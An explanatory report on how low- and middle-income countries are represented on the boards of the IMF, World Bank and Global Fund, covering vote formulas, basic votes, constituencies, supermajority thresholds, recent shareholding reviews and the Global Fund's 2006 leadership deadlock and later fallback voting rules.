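# How developing countries are represented on boards that allocate global health and scientific resources

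## What allocation boards decide and how countries are represented on them

The 25 countries that the World Bank classes as low-income hold about 2 per cent of the votes at its main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, according to the Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026). At the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, by contrast, implementing countries (those that receive its grants) and civil society organisations together hold half the votes.

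Both organisations have an allocation board, a governing body that decides who receives a scarce shared resource or sets the rules for deciding. Other such boards handle vaccines, medicines and research money. Most applicants are low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), meaning those below the World Bank's high-income line, and how much say they have varies widely between boards.

### Four organisations and what they hand out

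The IMF has 191 member countries and lends to governments in economic crisis, paying out in instalments as the borrower carries out agreed reforms. In November 2025 it had 21 programmes running, worth $115 billion, and Mexico, Argentina and Ukraine accounted for $60 billion of that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025). Poorer members borrow on easier terms from a separate pot, the Poverty Reduction and Growth Trust; the IMF's *International Monetary Fund Annual Report 2025* (2025) puts lending to 13 low-income countries at $9 billion, out of $63 billion for the year. (The IMF uses "low-income" for a wider group than the World Bank does.)

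The World Bank finances development projects such as roads, housing and job training. The IBRD lends at market-based rates, mostly to middle-income countries. A second arm, the International Development Association (IDA), gives grants and cheap loans to 76 of the poorest countries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank* (2026), the two arms together approved $90 billion in the year to June 2026, $40 billion of it from IDA.

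The Global Fund uses money from governments, foundations and companies to make grants to low- and middle-income countries for preventing and treating AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, helps lower-income countries buy and deliver vaccines. The governments it supports pay part of the cost, and their share rises with national income.

Countries that borrow from the IMF and the World Bank are also part-owners, because every member subscribes capital and gets votes in return. The Global Fund and Gavi have no shareholders, so their founders needed another basis for allocating board seats.

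### What a board may decide

A board can decide the total amount available to allocate. In October 2024 the IMF's Executive Board endorsed a long-run lending capacity of 2.7 billion special drawing rights (the IMF's unit of account) a year for the Poverty Reduction and Growth Trust. That is about $3.7 billion, more than twice the pre-pandemic capacity, according to the IMF's *Lending*. Often, though, the board does not control the total. Donors negotiate IDA's funding among themselves every three years, and national legislatures must then approve their countries' contributions. The US administration has asked Congress for $887 million for IDA in fiscal year 2027, which would be the smallest US contribution in more than 20 years.

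A board can also set the rule for sharing resources. The IMF's main rule is based on each member's quota, which is its assessed subscription. A country may normally borrow up to 200 per cent of its quota in a year and 600 per cent in all. The quota also largely determines a member's votes, so a country with a small quota has little say over the lending limits and, in absolute terms, a low limit of its own. IDA uses a simpler rule, an income threshold of $1,365 per person for the 2027 fiscal year, with some exceptions.

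Boards also decide on individual awards. In September 2026 the IMF (2026) announced that its board had completed the latest reviews of two loan arrangements with Liberia. The World Bank approved 384 projects in its 2026 fiscal year, more than seven a week, and each needed only half of the voting power.

Last, a board may choose the organisation's head and decide how seats and votes on the board itself are distributed. Every World Bank president so far has been a US citizen nominated by the United States.

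A country can have a voice in one of these decisions and almost none in the others, and earlier decisions constrain later ones. Pattillo (2026), in *A Shift Toward Net Repayment?*, found that the share of borrowers repaying more to the Poverty Reduction and Growth Trust than they received from it reached a record in 2026. For low-income countries as a whole, Pattillo expects the net flow to turn negative around the end of the decade. This shift results from large loans made earlier in the decade, which are now falling due, and from the lending capacity and access rules already in force, not from a board member's proposal. A director who can speak only when a particular loan comes up does so after that capacity and those rules have been set. Pattillo wants the IMF's members to address the shift deliberately rather than let it happen by default.

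### Seats, votes, vetoes and staff

A seat gives its holder the right to attend meetings, see the papers and speak, but not always to vote. The Global Fund's *Board* lists 20 voting members and eight non-voting members. An official of the Qatar Fund for Development holds one of the non-voting seats, which represents smaller public donors. Countries may also share a seat. The IBRD has 189 member countries and 25 executive directors, so most countries belong to a constituency, a group that shares one seat and chooses who fills it.

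Members may have equal votes, as the Global Fund's 20 voting members do, or weighted votes, as at the IMF and the World Bank, where members with larger economies or contributions get more votes.

Whether a member has a veto, the power to stop a decision, depends on the voting threshold as much as on the member's votes. Major policy decisions at the IMF require 85 per cent of the voting power, so the United States, with 16.49 per cent, can block them alone. An ordinary loan requires 50 per cent, so the United States needs allies to block one. Countries with few votes can also veto a decision if enough of them act together to form a blocking minority, the smallest set of votes that can stop a motion.

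Before a board meeting, someone has to read the documents, consult the governments being represented and draft a position. A director who does this for more than 20 governments needs more staff than one who does it for a single finance ministry.

The World Bank's latest review of its shareholding, which ended in 2026, shows how differently members treat these four things. Executive directors discussed raising the basic votes that every member holds equally, adding another seat for sub-Saharan Africa, and requiring a double majority to appoint the president, so that a candidate would have to win two separate counts. None of these proposals had enough support. The directors did agree to make permanent an extra research analyst for each director who represents 20 or more countries, to train board officials, to host 35 seconded officials from client countries each year instead of 30, and to set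 up a working group on low-income countries. The Development Committee described the package as reflecting "consensus, budget neutrality and incremental progress". The most likely explanation is that a larger vote share for one country means a smaller share for another, whereas an extra analyst costs the other members almost nothing. An analyst helps an overstretched office, but does not give a director with 2 per cent of the votes the power to block a decision.

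### What makes a board's decisions acceptable

Countries may accept a board for what it delivers even if they have little say in it, or reject a generous board because others run it. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf 1998) distinguishes two reasons why people might be obliged to obey a decision they dislike. A decision has input legitimacy if it grew out of the preferences of the people it binds, and output legitimacy if it serves their common interest by solving problems they could not solve separately. For example, a health minister might accept a vaccine allocation because the ministry helped write the rule, or because the country received the vaccines.

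Input and output legitimacy can conflict. Consensus has strong input legitimacy because everyone has agreed to the decision, but Scharpf warned that where interests diverge, the search for agreement may prevent any effective solution. Majority voting gets more done, but it gives the losers a reason to comply only if the majority takes the minority's welfare into account. Scharpf thought this required a strong sense of belonging together. Donors and recipients on a global board have little of that, so a bare majority on either side is a shaky basis for binding the other.

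In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, Scharpf (2003) argued that the need for justification grows with the interests at stake. If this also holds for global boards, a routine project loan needs less justification than a ruling on who gets a scarce medicine first. Scharpf also observed that the veto positions that protect people against the abuse of power reduce the capacity to act. On this account, neither good results nor strong participation fully makes up for a lack of the other.

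In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane (2006) distinguish an institution's right to rule from the widespread belief that it has that right. Their criteria are for judging the right itself, so they don't settle whether LMICs would accept a given board, which is a question about belief. They are still a good list of the grounds on which a government might give or withhold support.

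They begin with consent: democratic states that respect their citizens' rights should go on agreeing to the institution. They add three substantive criteria.

- Minimal moral acceptability: the institution does not persist in serious injustice, which means at least that it does not keep violating the least controversial human rights.
- Comparative benefit: it provides goods that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do significantly better at a tolerable cost of switching.
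- Institutional integrity: its conduct does not depart grossly from its own procedures and stated goals. Buchanan and Keohane cite Randall Stone's finding that the IMF of the 1990s enforced its loan conditions less strictly on countries with rich and powerful patrons.

The more of these standards an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. Outsiders can seldom judge this without help, so Buchanan and Keohane also ask for what they call epistemic virtues. The institution should produce reliable information, provide it in usable form to those who hold the institution to account, and let others dispute who those people should be. The last requirement matters most. Buchanan and Keohane consider the World Bank highly accountable, but to its biggest donors, and more accountability of that sort might only entrench the problem.

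The consent criterion does not fit LMICs well. Some of their governments are not democratic, and Buchanan and Keohane deny that the consent of such governments can make an institution legitimate. They also doubt that a weak democracy consents freely when staying out would do it serious harm. They concede that because democratic states tend to be richer, a test based on those states' consent could work against the world's worst-off people. As a remedy, they propose that non-governmental organisations and other outsiders scrutinise the institution by collecting and interpreting information about it. The Global Fund goes further and gives civil society organisations votes, which adds to their influence but means they are no longer fully an outside check on the decisions they vote on.

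### Paralysis

Boards can also lose support by failing to act. From here on, "paralysis" means failing to decide in time something that most members want decided, counting each member equally whatever their voting weight. How long a board has depends on the matter. A government running out of foreign currency may need a decision within weeks, while a review of quotas can take years. A proposal that fails because most members oppose it is not paralysis.

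The IMF's pending quota increase is a mild case of one large member holding up an approved change. The Fund's governors approved a 50 per cent rise in 2023, but it cannot take effect without the United States. In April 2026 the managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was still waiting for the US Congress to authorise the American part, according to Reuters' *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower* (2026), so members' quotas had not changed. The damage so far seems limited, because the IMF has other money to lend. The World Bank's failure to raise basic votes is harder to classify. Support fell short of the necessary 85 per cent of voting power, but the review's report does not tally the countries for and against, so the cause may have been a few large members or widespread reluctance.

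Buchanan and Keohane favour a strong presumption of transparency, but they acknowledge David Stasavage's argument that negotiators who bargain in public posture more aggressively, which makes talks more likely to break down.

### A scientific AI as something to share

The same questions would arise over access to a scientific AI, meaning a very capable system that answers scientific questions and does not pursue goals of its own in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a design, called Scientist AI. One part generates theories to explain the available data, and another estimates the probability that an answer to a question is true or that an event will happen. People would decide what to do with the estimate. Bengio and colleagues expect such a predictor to speed up research in healthcare and other fields, and to become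 more accurate with more computing power. Computing power is expensive and finite, so good answers could be both valuable and scarce. A health ministry with a question about drug-resistant malaria and a company with one about a cancer drug might want the same machines in the same week, and someone would have to decide who gets to use them.

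## Votes weighted by economic size at the IMF and World Bank

At the IMF and the World Bank, the size of a member's economy largely determines its votes, though indirectly. Staff use a formula to calculate a suggested share for each member from economic data. The governors, usually one finance minister or central bank head per country, then decide whether to move the actual shares towards the suggested ones. They seldom do. The IMF last agreed on such a shift in 2010 and the World Bank in 2018. Each member also receives the same small number of additional votes.

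### From an economy to an IMF quota

The IMF's current formula dates from 2008. It combines four measures, each taken as a country's share of the world total.

- Gross domestic product has half the weight. The figure is a blend of GDP at market exchange rates (60 per cent) and GDP at purchasing power parity (40 per cent), which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries.
- Openness, with 30 per cent, adds up a country's payments to and receipts from the rest of the world for trade, income and transfers.
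- Variability, with 15 per cent, measures how sharply those receipts and the country's capital flows swing. It is a rough guide to how likely the country is to need a loan.
- Official reserves have the last 5 per cent.

Staff then raise the weighted sum to the power of 0.95, which compresses the range, and rescale the results to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose a country has 0.2 per cent of world GDP, 0.3 per cent of openness, 0.4 per cent of variability and 0.1 per cent of reserves. Its weighted sum is 0.10 + 0.09 + 0.06 + 0.005, or 0.255 per cent. Compression raises that to 0.273 and lowers a large economy's 20 per cent to 17.2, so the large economy's share falls from 78 to 63 times the small country's.

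The formula's result only guides quota decisions. China's calculated share is roughly double its actual quota share of 6.4 per cent, and the gap will remain until the governors vote to change it. In a paper on principles for reform, the IMF (2026) acknowledged that members disagree about whether the 2008 formula is still simple, transparent and broadly acceptable. Members have agreed to develop a new one.

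An IMF member gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs) of its quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member, currently about 1,450. Tuvalu has the smallest quota, which gives it only 25 votes, so nearly all its voting power comes from basic votes. They make almost no difference to the United States, which has about 830,000 votes from its quota. Each member used to get 250 basic votes, and as quotas grew, basic votes shrank to about 2 per cent of total votes. A reform agreed in 2008 fixed their share at 5.5 per cent.

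The United States has 16.49 per cent of the votes at the IMF and China has 6.08 per cent. The 45 countries of sub-Saharan Africa have about 3.5 per cent of the quotas but, because of basic votes, about 4.6 per cent of the votes. On a few questions about the use of the IMF's money, members gain votes if others have drawn their currency and lose votes if they have borrowed.

### The World Bank's Dynamic Formula

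At the IBRD, the World Bank's main lending arm, a country's votes depend on its shares, and the benchmark for shares is the Dynamic Formula. According to the Development Committee, a group of ministers that advises the governors of the World Bank and the IMF, the formula gives 80 per cent of the weight to a blend of GDP measures and 20 per cent to contributions to IDA, the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. A compression factor then narrows the spread between the largest and smallest shareholders.

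Donors can defend the IDA component as a reward for generosity, but a country that receives IDA money and gives none scores zero on a fifth of the formula. BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, rejects the same idea at the IMF. In September 2026 its finance ministers and central bank governors said that voluntary contributions should not affect quotas, representation or votes, according to The Pioneer's *BRICS seeks bigger say in World Bank, IMF, slams unilateral tariffs* (2026).

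Vote shares depend on how economic size is measured as well as on how much weight it is given. In a working paper on the Bank's voting reforms, Vestergaard and Wade cite a World Bank figure that puts low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) at 58 per cent of world income in 2015, at purchasing power parity. High-income countries hold more than 60 per cent of the Bank's votes, according to *World Bank shareholding review must deliver a better deal for African governments* (2025) by the Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group that monitors the Bank and the IMF. The gap between income and votes is smaller at market exchange rates, which give a lower value to output in poorer countries. A new formula that put more weight on purchasing power would therefore move votes towards LMICs as a group, though China and India would gain most of them.

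Each IBRD share carries one vote, and members must pay to take up the shares the governors allot to them, which some cannot easily afford. During the latest review, directors raised concerns that tight budgets and a complicated process might stop some countries from buying the shares set aside for them in the 2018 capital increase. The United States holds just over 15 per cent of the votes, China about 6 per cent, and sub-Saharan Africa between 5 and 6 per cent.

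### What more basic votes would do for the poorest

Basic votes make up 5.55 per cent of the IBRD's total. In the review that ended in 2026, the Bank's directors considered raising them to 8 per cent, which would increase the voting share of the 25 low-income countries from its current level of about 2 per cent.

Basic votes make up 5.55 per cent of the total and are divided equally among 189 members, so each member has 0.0294 per cent and the 25 countries together have 0.73 per cent. The other 1.27 points or so of their 2 per cent come from shares. If basic votes were raised to 8 per cent of the total, each member's basic votes would rise to 0.0423 per cent, and the 25 countries' to 1.06 per cent. Votes from shares would fall from 94.45 to 92 per cent of the total, which would reduce the 25 countries' votes from shares proportionally, to 1.23 per cent.

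| | Basic votes at 5.55% | Basic votes at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic votes of one member | 0.029% | 0.042% |
| Basic votes of the 25 low-income countries | 0.73% | 1.06% |
| Their votes from shares | 1.27% | 1.23% |
| Their total | 2.0% | 2.3% |

A gain of 0.3 percentage points would not let these countries pass or block any decision they cannot pass or block now. By the same calculation, basic votes would have to make up about 31 per cent of the total for the 25 countries to hold 5 per cent of the vote. If every member had the same number of votes, the 25 countries would hold 13 per cent.

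Any member whose shareholding is below the average of one 189th, or 0.53 per cent, gains voting share when basic votes rise. Most members are below the average because a few have very large holdings. A member with 16 per cent of the votes would drop to about 15.6 per cent.

### How 25 directors cast everyone's votes

Each country casts its own votes on the board of governors, but the governors normally meet only once a year and delegate most of their powers to an executive board. Each organisation's executive board has 25 directors, who between them cast all the members' votes.

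The United States, China and a few other countries each have their own director, but most countries share one. Argentina, Bolivia, Chile, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay form one constituency, according to the Development Committee's (2026) list for its April meeting. Olga Fuentes represented them at the Bank and Leonardo Madcur at the IMF. A director must cast a constituency's votes as a single block, so if four of the six governments favour a motion and two oppose it, all six countries' votes still go the same way.

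Some constituencies combine rich and poor countries. Canada's director, for example, also casts the votes of several Caribbean states. A poor country's votes can therefore count towards a position its own government dislikes. With these votes and the high-income majority at the Bank, directors from high-income countries could pass an ordinary decision without the support of any director from a low- or middle-income country.

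In November 2024 the IMF added a 25th director's seat, which gave sub-Saharan Africa its third (Bretton Woods Project, *IMFC Chair's Statement analysis Annual Meetings 2024*, 2024). Each African director now has fewer countries to consult, but the region's voting power is the same because three directors share the votes that two used to cast. The World Bank's members had agreed on a third African seat in 2010.

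### The World Bank's 2025 Shareholding Review

The Bank's members review its shareholding every five years. The 2025 review began in January of that year, and the directors reported on it in April 2026 after 16 meetings. They first compared each country's actual shareholding with its share under the Dynamic Formula. By this measure, 45 countries with 47.5 per cent of the shares were under-represented, and the other 144, with 52.5 per cent, were over-represented.

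The Bank's formula measures economic size and donations, so a small, poor country can have a larger share of votes than the formula would give it and still have almost no votes. Large economies that have outgrown their shares want the Bank to follow the formula more closely. The poorest countries need protection from the formula, because following it strictly would shrink their share further.

A rule called Smallest Poor Protection shields all low-income countries, and lower-middle-income countries with less than 0.4 per cent of the shares, from dilution of their voting power. It does not give them new votes.

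The directors looked at 17 simulations of changes. Ten would have issued between 30,000 and 250,000 new shares. The first three of these were only illustrative and left out the protection for the smallest poor countries. Another of the ten would have given 30,000 shares only to under-represented countries below the high-income line. Six simulations used existing shares that no country held. One of these would have given 20,000 shares to the smallest poor countries, and another would have split 20,000 equally between that group and under-represented developing countries. The last simulated the rise in basic votes to 8 per cent.

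None of the proposals led to a change. Issuing new shares requires 75 per cent of the voting power, and support fell short, as it had in the 2020 review. Raising basic votes would have meant amending the Articles of Agreement, the Bank's founding treaty. The directors found support for considering this, but not the 85 per cent needed to approve it. Some directors also proposed an extra African seat, which would have been the board's 26th and the region's fourth, but that proposal failed too.

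The division was not strictly between rich and poor countries. At the October 2025 meetings, the British minister Jenny Chapman asked for more votes for the countries that rely most on the Bank, especially low-income countries, and for concrete proposals by the spring (Chapman, 2025, *World Bank Group and International Monetary Fund 2025 Development Committee Plenary*). In its progress report for the same meetings, the Development Committee (2025) recorded that some shareholders saw no case for any adjustment.

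In April 2026 the Development Committee's members only "acknowledged" the Review's report (*DC Chair Spring Statement*, 2026). In Bangkok on 15 October they adopted a report to governors on the Review, according to a Chinese account, Eastmoney's *蓝佛安出席2026年世界银行发展委员会第114次会议* (2026). The April report had left one possible way for votes to shift before the next review in 2030. The directors were still to consider what to do with unallocated shares after the deadline for subscribing to the 2018 capital increase, and they had promised the governors an update before the Bangkok meeting.

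### A larger IMF with the same shares

In December 2023, the IMF's governors concluded their 16th General Review of Quotas by approving a 50 per cent increase in every member's quota, which would leave members' shares unchanged. Many members would also have supported a realignment of shares, according to the IMF's account of the proposal, reproduced by the news site Context.ph. The governors instead asked the Executive Board to develop possible approaches to realignment by June 2025, including a new quota formula.

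Even the uniform rise has yet to take effect. Members with 85 per cent of all quotas must first consent, and the United States has about 17.4 per cent, so the rise needs American consent. The American governor must have voted for the increase in 2023, since approval also needed 85 per cent of the votes, but consent depends on Congress. In October 2024, ministers on the International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC), which advises the IMF's governors, were aiming for mid-November, according to the IMF's *Press Release No. 24/396* (2024). The deadline has moved repeatedly since. In November 2025 the Executive Board extended it by six months to 15 May 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), and the IMF has since issued another extension paper, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026).

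On 14 October 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the administration was still working to secure congressional approval, according to the news site Newsroom America's *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). The quota increase that the governors agreed in 2010 was also delayed in Congress and came into force only in January 2016. Two members had still not consented to their own part of it by October 2025, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ* (2025), but they were too small to delay the increase for the others.

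The United States loses no influence by delaying. If the other members' quotas rose by half while the American quota stayed the same, the US share of the votes would fall below 12 per cent and the country would lose its veto. The 85 per cent consent rule prevents this.

Work on the 17th review, which is supposed to deal with the distribution of quotas, has slipped too. By April 2025 the members had given up on the June deadline and wanted only a set of principles by spring 2026, a change that the Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC Chair Statement analysis Spring Meetings 2025* (2025) described as a downgrade. The resulting Diriyah Guiding Principles, eight short statements, went to the Executive Board on 6 April 2026. Later that month the IMFC endorsed them as a guide for the 17th review and beyond, in a statement published by Japan's Ministry of Finance.

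Under the principles, quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, which would favour China and other fast-growing countries. The poorest members should keep their quota shares and their representation, with the 2025 Executive Board as the baseline, which gives some protection to the third African seat. No single review should change any member's share too much. All members should also carry out what they have agreed in a timely manner, which calls to mind delays in the US Congress. The principles do not include numbers, a formula or dates.

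The limit on how much quota shares can change in a single review could matter most. The 2010 reform raised China's share from about 4 to 6.4 per cent. At that pace, closing the present gap between China's actual and calculated shares would take about three more reviews, or some 15 years at the usual interval.

The Bangkok meetings did not produce a schedule. The IMFC called on members to finish approving the 16th review and to advance the 17th under the Diriyah principles, according to a Chinese summary, TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议*. China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, asked there for early agreement on a new formula and a clear timetable and roadmap. The IMF's Articles of Agreement require a general review at least every five years, so the 17th should end by December 2028, counting from December 2023. However, a review can end without any change in quotas.

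Bessent also wants a new formula and a realignment that reflects members' place in the world economy, so the two largest members agree in principle. But he added that future reviews should depend on whether the IMF needs more resources, and said that it has enough. This could well stall the realignment, because members have usually shifted shares by dividing a quota increase unequally. Without an increase, one member can gain only if another accepts a smaller quota.

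### Why a supermajority protects the votes behind it

Members can change the distribution of votes only through a vote under the existing distribution. Quota changes at the IMF and amendments to the founding treaties of both organisations need 85 per cent of the votes. The United States holds more than 15 per cent at each, so it can veto these changes, including those that would end its veto. At the IMF, its share would fall to 15 per cent if total votes grew by about 10 per cent and it received none of the new ones. A selective increase of that size for under-represented countries is quite conceivable, but it could not pass without American votes.

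Amendments to the treaties also need the support of three fifths of the members, regardless of their voting weight. Small countries can therefore block an amendment if enough of them act together. LMICs as a group also have enough weighted votes to block one, but neither power helps them get changes they want.

The threshold is only part of the explanation. Countries that are over-represented by the Bank's own formula hold 52.5 per cent of the shares. If they all voted to keep what they had, a full realignment would fail even under simple majority rule. Higher thresholds let a much smaller group block it. At 75 per cent, holders of a little under half of those shares could block a change. At 85 per cent, just over 15 per cent of all votes is enough, and the United States has that by itself.

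Most members would gain from an increase in basic votes. If members had voted solely to protect or increase their own shares, a comfortable majority of them would have supported the change, but it would have lost the weighted vote. That would be paralysis, but nobody has published a tally, and a government may have had reasons to oppose a change that would have raised its share by at most about a hundredth of a percentage point.

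INET's *Why the World Bank's Governance Reform Is Stuck* (2025), a short article based on Vestergaard and Wade's paper, puts the Bank's repeated attempts at reform since 2008 in the context of growing rivalry between major powers. It appeared just before the October 2025 meetings and already described the review as a stalemate. Rivalry makes a supermajority harder to reach because a shift towards the formula would mostly benefit China, and the United States is the member best able to stop it.

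### The case for weighted votes

The main defence of weighted voting is based on the financial risk that members bear. The IBRD raises most of its money by selling bonds. Its members have paid in less than a tenth of their subscribed capital, and the Bank can call on them for the rest if it cannot repay its bondholders. That guarantee helps the IBRD keep its AAA credit rating, the highest there is. It can therefore borrow cheaply and pass the low rates on to middle-income countries, which would pay more if they borrowed in their own names. Under the principles agreed by the shareholders, shareholding brings both rights and responsibilities, and every member has an interest in the rating.

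At the IMF the connection is more direct, because quotas supply the money it lends. The American quota is about 83 billion SDRs. A finance ministry that commits this much has good reason to want a say in how much the IMF lends and on what terms. If large contributors lost that say, some might contribute less, leaving less for borrowers.

This is a good argument for giving contributors more weight in decisions about financial risk. It is weaker for other decisions that use the same votes, such as the choice of a president. It also does not justify ruling out a change as small as the one the Bank's directors considered. Raising basic votes to 8 per cent would take about 0.4 percentage points from a member with 16 per cent of the votes, which seems unlikely to worry bondholders. Borrowers can also argue that they help to finance the Bank through the interest they pay. The Dynamic Formula counts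 donors' gifts to IDA but not this interest.

A second defence of weighted voting is that the votes seldom matter, because both boards take most decisions by consensus. The chair normally judges the sense of the meeting without a formal count. A director with 2 per cent of the votes can speak, bargain and sometimes persuade, and colleagues who need agreement have a reason to listen. But all the directors can work out how a formal vote would probably go, and this affects what they will accept.

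Consensus also works differently for loans than for reform of the board. Directors generally want some decision on a loan, and a small group may win changes to it by objecting. But members who like the present distribution of votes can keep it by declining to agree to a new one. In the 2025 Review, the directors chose to work through open dialogue and consensus-building, and after 14 months the shares were unchanged.

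The argument from risk depends on how an organisation raises its money. The Global Fund has no bondholders or callable capital, so a donor risks only the money it has pledged. This made it easier for donors to accept a board on which their votes do not grow with their contributions.

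## Equal votes for donors and recipients at the Global Fund

The United States has one of the 20 votes on the Global Fund's board, and so does the member who represents 22 countries in eastern and southern Africa. The board counts the votes of donors and recipients separately, and a contested motion has to pass in both groups.

### Two groups of ten

In its bylaws, the Global Fund (2022) divides the voting members into two groups.

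- The donor group has eight seats for donors, mostly governments, some of which share a seat. Private foundations have one more seat and companies another.
- The implementer group has seven seats for governments of developing countries and three for non-governmental organisations (NGOs). One NGO member comes from a developing country and one from a developed country. The third must be a person living with HIV or come from a community living with tuberculosis or malaria.

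The governments of implementing countries hold only seven of the board's 20 voting seats. Each of the World Health Organization's six regions has one of the seven, and Africa has a second. The member for affected communities had no vote at first but had gained one by 2004, according to *A concept in flux*, a study of accountability in global health.

Members must first try to reach consensus. If they cannot, any voting member may call for a vote, and the motion then needs the support of two thirds of the members present in each group. At full attendance, that is seven of the ten donors and seven of the ten implementers, so four members of either group can block a motion. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because the threshold is based on the number of members present. Absences can make blocking easier, since three members are enough if only eight of a group's ten attend.

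The seven governments can pass a motion in the implementer group without the NGOs' votes only if all seven agree. The three NGO members can therefore block a motion if one government joins them, but not by themselves.

A single developing country has a small share of the votes. According to *Global constitutionalism, applied to global health governance*, some 170 LMICs share the same number of votes as 20 or so rich countries. Burundi shared its seat with 19 others, which gave it a twentieth of a vote, or 0.25 per cent of the total. That is more than the average low-income country's share at the IBRD, about 0.08 per cent, though the comparison is loose. A country with a twentieth of a vote can use it only if the other countries in its constituency agree. Some countries on the implementers' side, including Brazil and China, no longer apply for the Fund's money.

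The chair and vice-chair have no vote. One comes from the donor group and the other from the recipient group, and the groups swap the two posts every three years. Between meetings, the two can make urgent decisions on the board's behalf. If they disagree, the chair decides.

### The deadlock of 2006

In its first five years, the board failed only once to pass an important motion, a 2004 proposal to accept certain donations in kind. It then had to replace Richard Feachem, the Fund's first executive director.

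A nomination committee advertised the post, received 334 applications and, with the help of a search firm, cut them to five. *Board Plans Special Meeting After Failing to Choose an Executive Director* describes the candidates and the board's deliberations. Its author, Bernard Rivers, ran Aidspan, an organisation that monitors the Fund. The front runners were Michel Kazatchkine, France's AIDS ambassador and a former vice-chair of the board, and Michel Sidibé, a Malian who was a senior official at UNAIDS. The others were a former Norwegian development minister, a Republican member of the US Congress and the president of MTV Networks International. Board members interviewed all five by teleconference, then met in Guatemala City and argued for more than 20 hours over four days.

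Members could support more than one candidate. Kazatchkine had the support of all or almost all of the donors and about half of the recipients (as implementers were then called). Sidibé had the support of all or almost all of the recipients and about half of the donors. Each had about 15 of the 20 votes, more than two thirds of the board, but was about two votes short of the required seven in one of the groups.

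Repeated votes changed little. Half of the donors and half of the recipients would have accepted either man. The other donors would accept only Kazatchkine, and the other recipients only Sidibé. The board gave up and appointed a new nomination committee, with four members from each group and a chair who in effect had no vote. The committee was to draw up a new shortlist for a special meeting by mid-February 2007. The board eventually chose Kazatchkine, who took office that spring.

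Rivers, in *The Executive Director Selection*, called the failure a public embarrassment but defended the rule that had caused it. A laxer rule would have let most of one group force a choice through with a minority of the other, and the new director would have started with a weaker mandate. In *Global Fund Delays Leader Choice* (2006), the Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank in Washington, similarly judged the delay a bad outcome but the right decision in the circumstances. CGD thought that if the board had kept going, it would probably have chosen one of the two men, but half its members would have been clearly unhappy. It also preferred this untidy process to those at the World Bank and the IMF, where one country or bloc in effect picks the head.

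The delay seems to have done little harm. Feachem had already agreed to stay until the end of March 2007, and the Global Fund said its daily work would not suffer. Most members plainly wanted an appointment, but this was at most a mild case of paralysis because the post was never empty. A similar delay in allocating a scarce medicine during an epidemic would be far more serious.

Rivers's account of the lobbying casts doubt on how well equal votes worked as a safeguard, since they did not stop donors from using their money as leverage. Some European donors hinted broadly that their future contributions depended on which candidate was chosen, which caused resentment, even among other Europeans. Government leaders also promoted particular candidates, and some members appeared to be following instructions from their governments.

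The job also went to the donors' favourite, although about half of the recipients had supported him from the start. Every executive director so far has come from Europe or the United States. Recipients can veto a candidate under the double two-thirds rule, but they need seven donors' votes to appoint one.

### A failed election for chair

In 2009 the board could not agree on a new chair either. It was the implementers' turn to provide one, and this time the disagreement was mostly within their own group. Rivers's *A Board in Search of a Chair* describes the dispute without naming the three candidates, who were all ministers in developing countries.

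"Mr A" came from a government with a poor reputation on civil liberties and did badly in an informal video interview. Only a minority of the implementers seemed ready to vote for him. "Mr B" would stand only if nobody opposed him, and Mr A would not withdraw. "Mr C" was not a board member, and the bylaws then required the chair to be one. The member who held his constituency's seat refused to step aside for him. The board asked the sitting chair and vice-chair to stay on until a new election, due by mid-July.

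Rivers mainly blamed the membership requirement, not the voting threshold. The present bylaws do not contain the membership requirement, and the chair and vice-chair serve in a personal capacity. A nomination committee now searches for candidates before the board votes, a process the Global Fund's *Coordinating Group Board Leadership Report* describes for the 2026–2029 term. Erna Solberg, a former Norwegian prime minister, became chair in October 2026.

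### Points first, then lower thresholds

After the 2006 deadlock, Rivers suggested that the board agree on fallback thresholds before the next attempt, such as five of the ten votes in each group or 14 of the 20 votes overall. By approximate vote counts, Kazatchkine and Sidibé would both have met either threshold, so lowering the threshold alone would not have produced a single winner.

The board's current procedure deals with this by first reducing the field to one candidate. The Global Fund (2026) explained the procedure to board members in a paper for their February 2026 meeting. The points system dates from 2012, and the falling thresholds date from October 2017, shortly before the board chose Peter Sands as executive director.

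1. Members hold a straw poll, giving 5 points to their first choice, 3 to their second, 1 to their third and none to their fourth.
2. Unless a very clear consensus emerges, they score the candidates again in the same way. The candidate with the fewest points drops out, and the rounds continue until one remains.
3. Members vote yes or no on that candidate, who needs two thirds of each group as usual.
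4. If the vote fails, the threshold falls in up to three steps. The first requires two thirds of the whole board and more than half of each group. The second requires only two thirds of the whole board, and the third only more than half of it.

The board approved the fallbacks before any voting began, so that members would judge them on their merits and not by which candidate they helped.

Rivers describes the 2006 votes precisely enough to test the thresholds. The table assumes that all 20 members vote and that the candidate gets all ten votes in one group and five or six in the other, since "about half" could mean either.

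| Threshold | Votes needed | With 10 and 5 | With 10 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | 7 in each group | Fails | Fails |
| First fallback | 14 overall and 6 in each group | Fails | Passes |
| Second fallback | 14 overall | Passes | Already passed |
| Third fallback | 11 overall | Already passed | Already passed |

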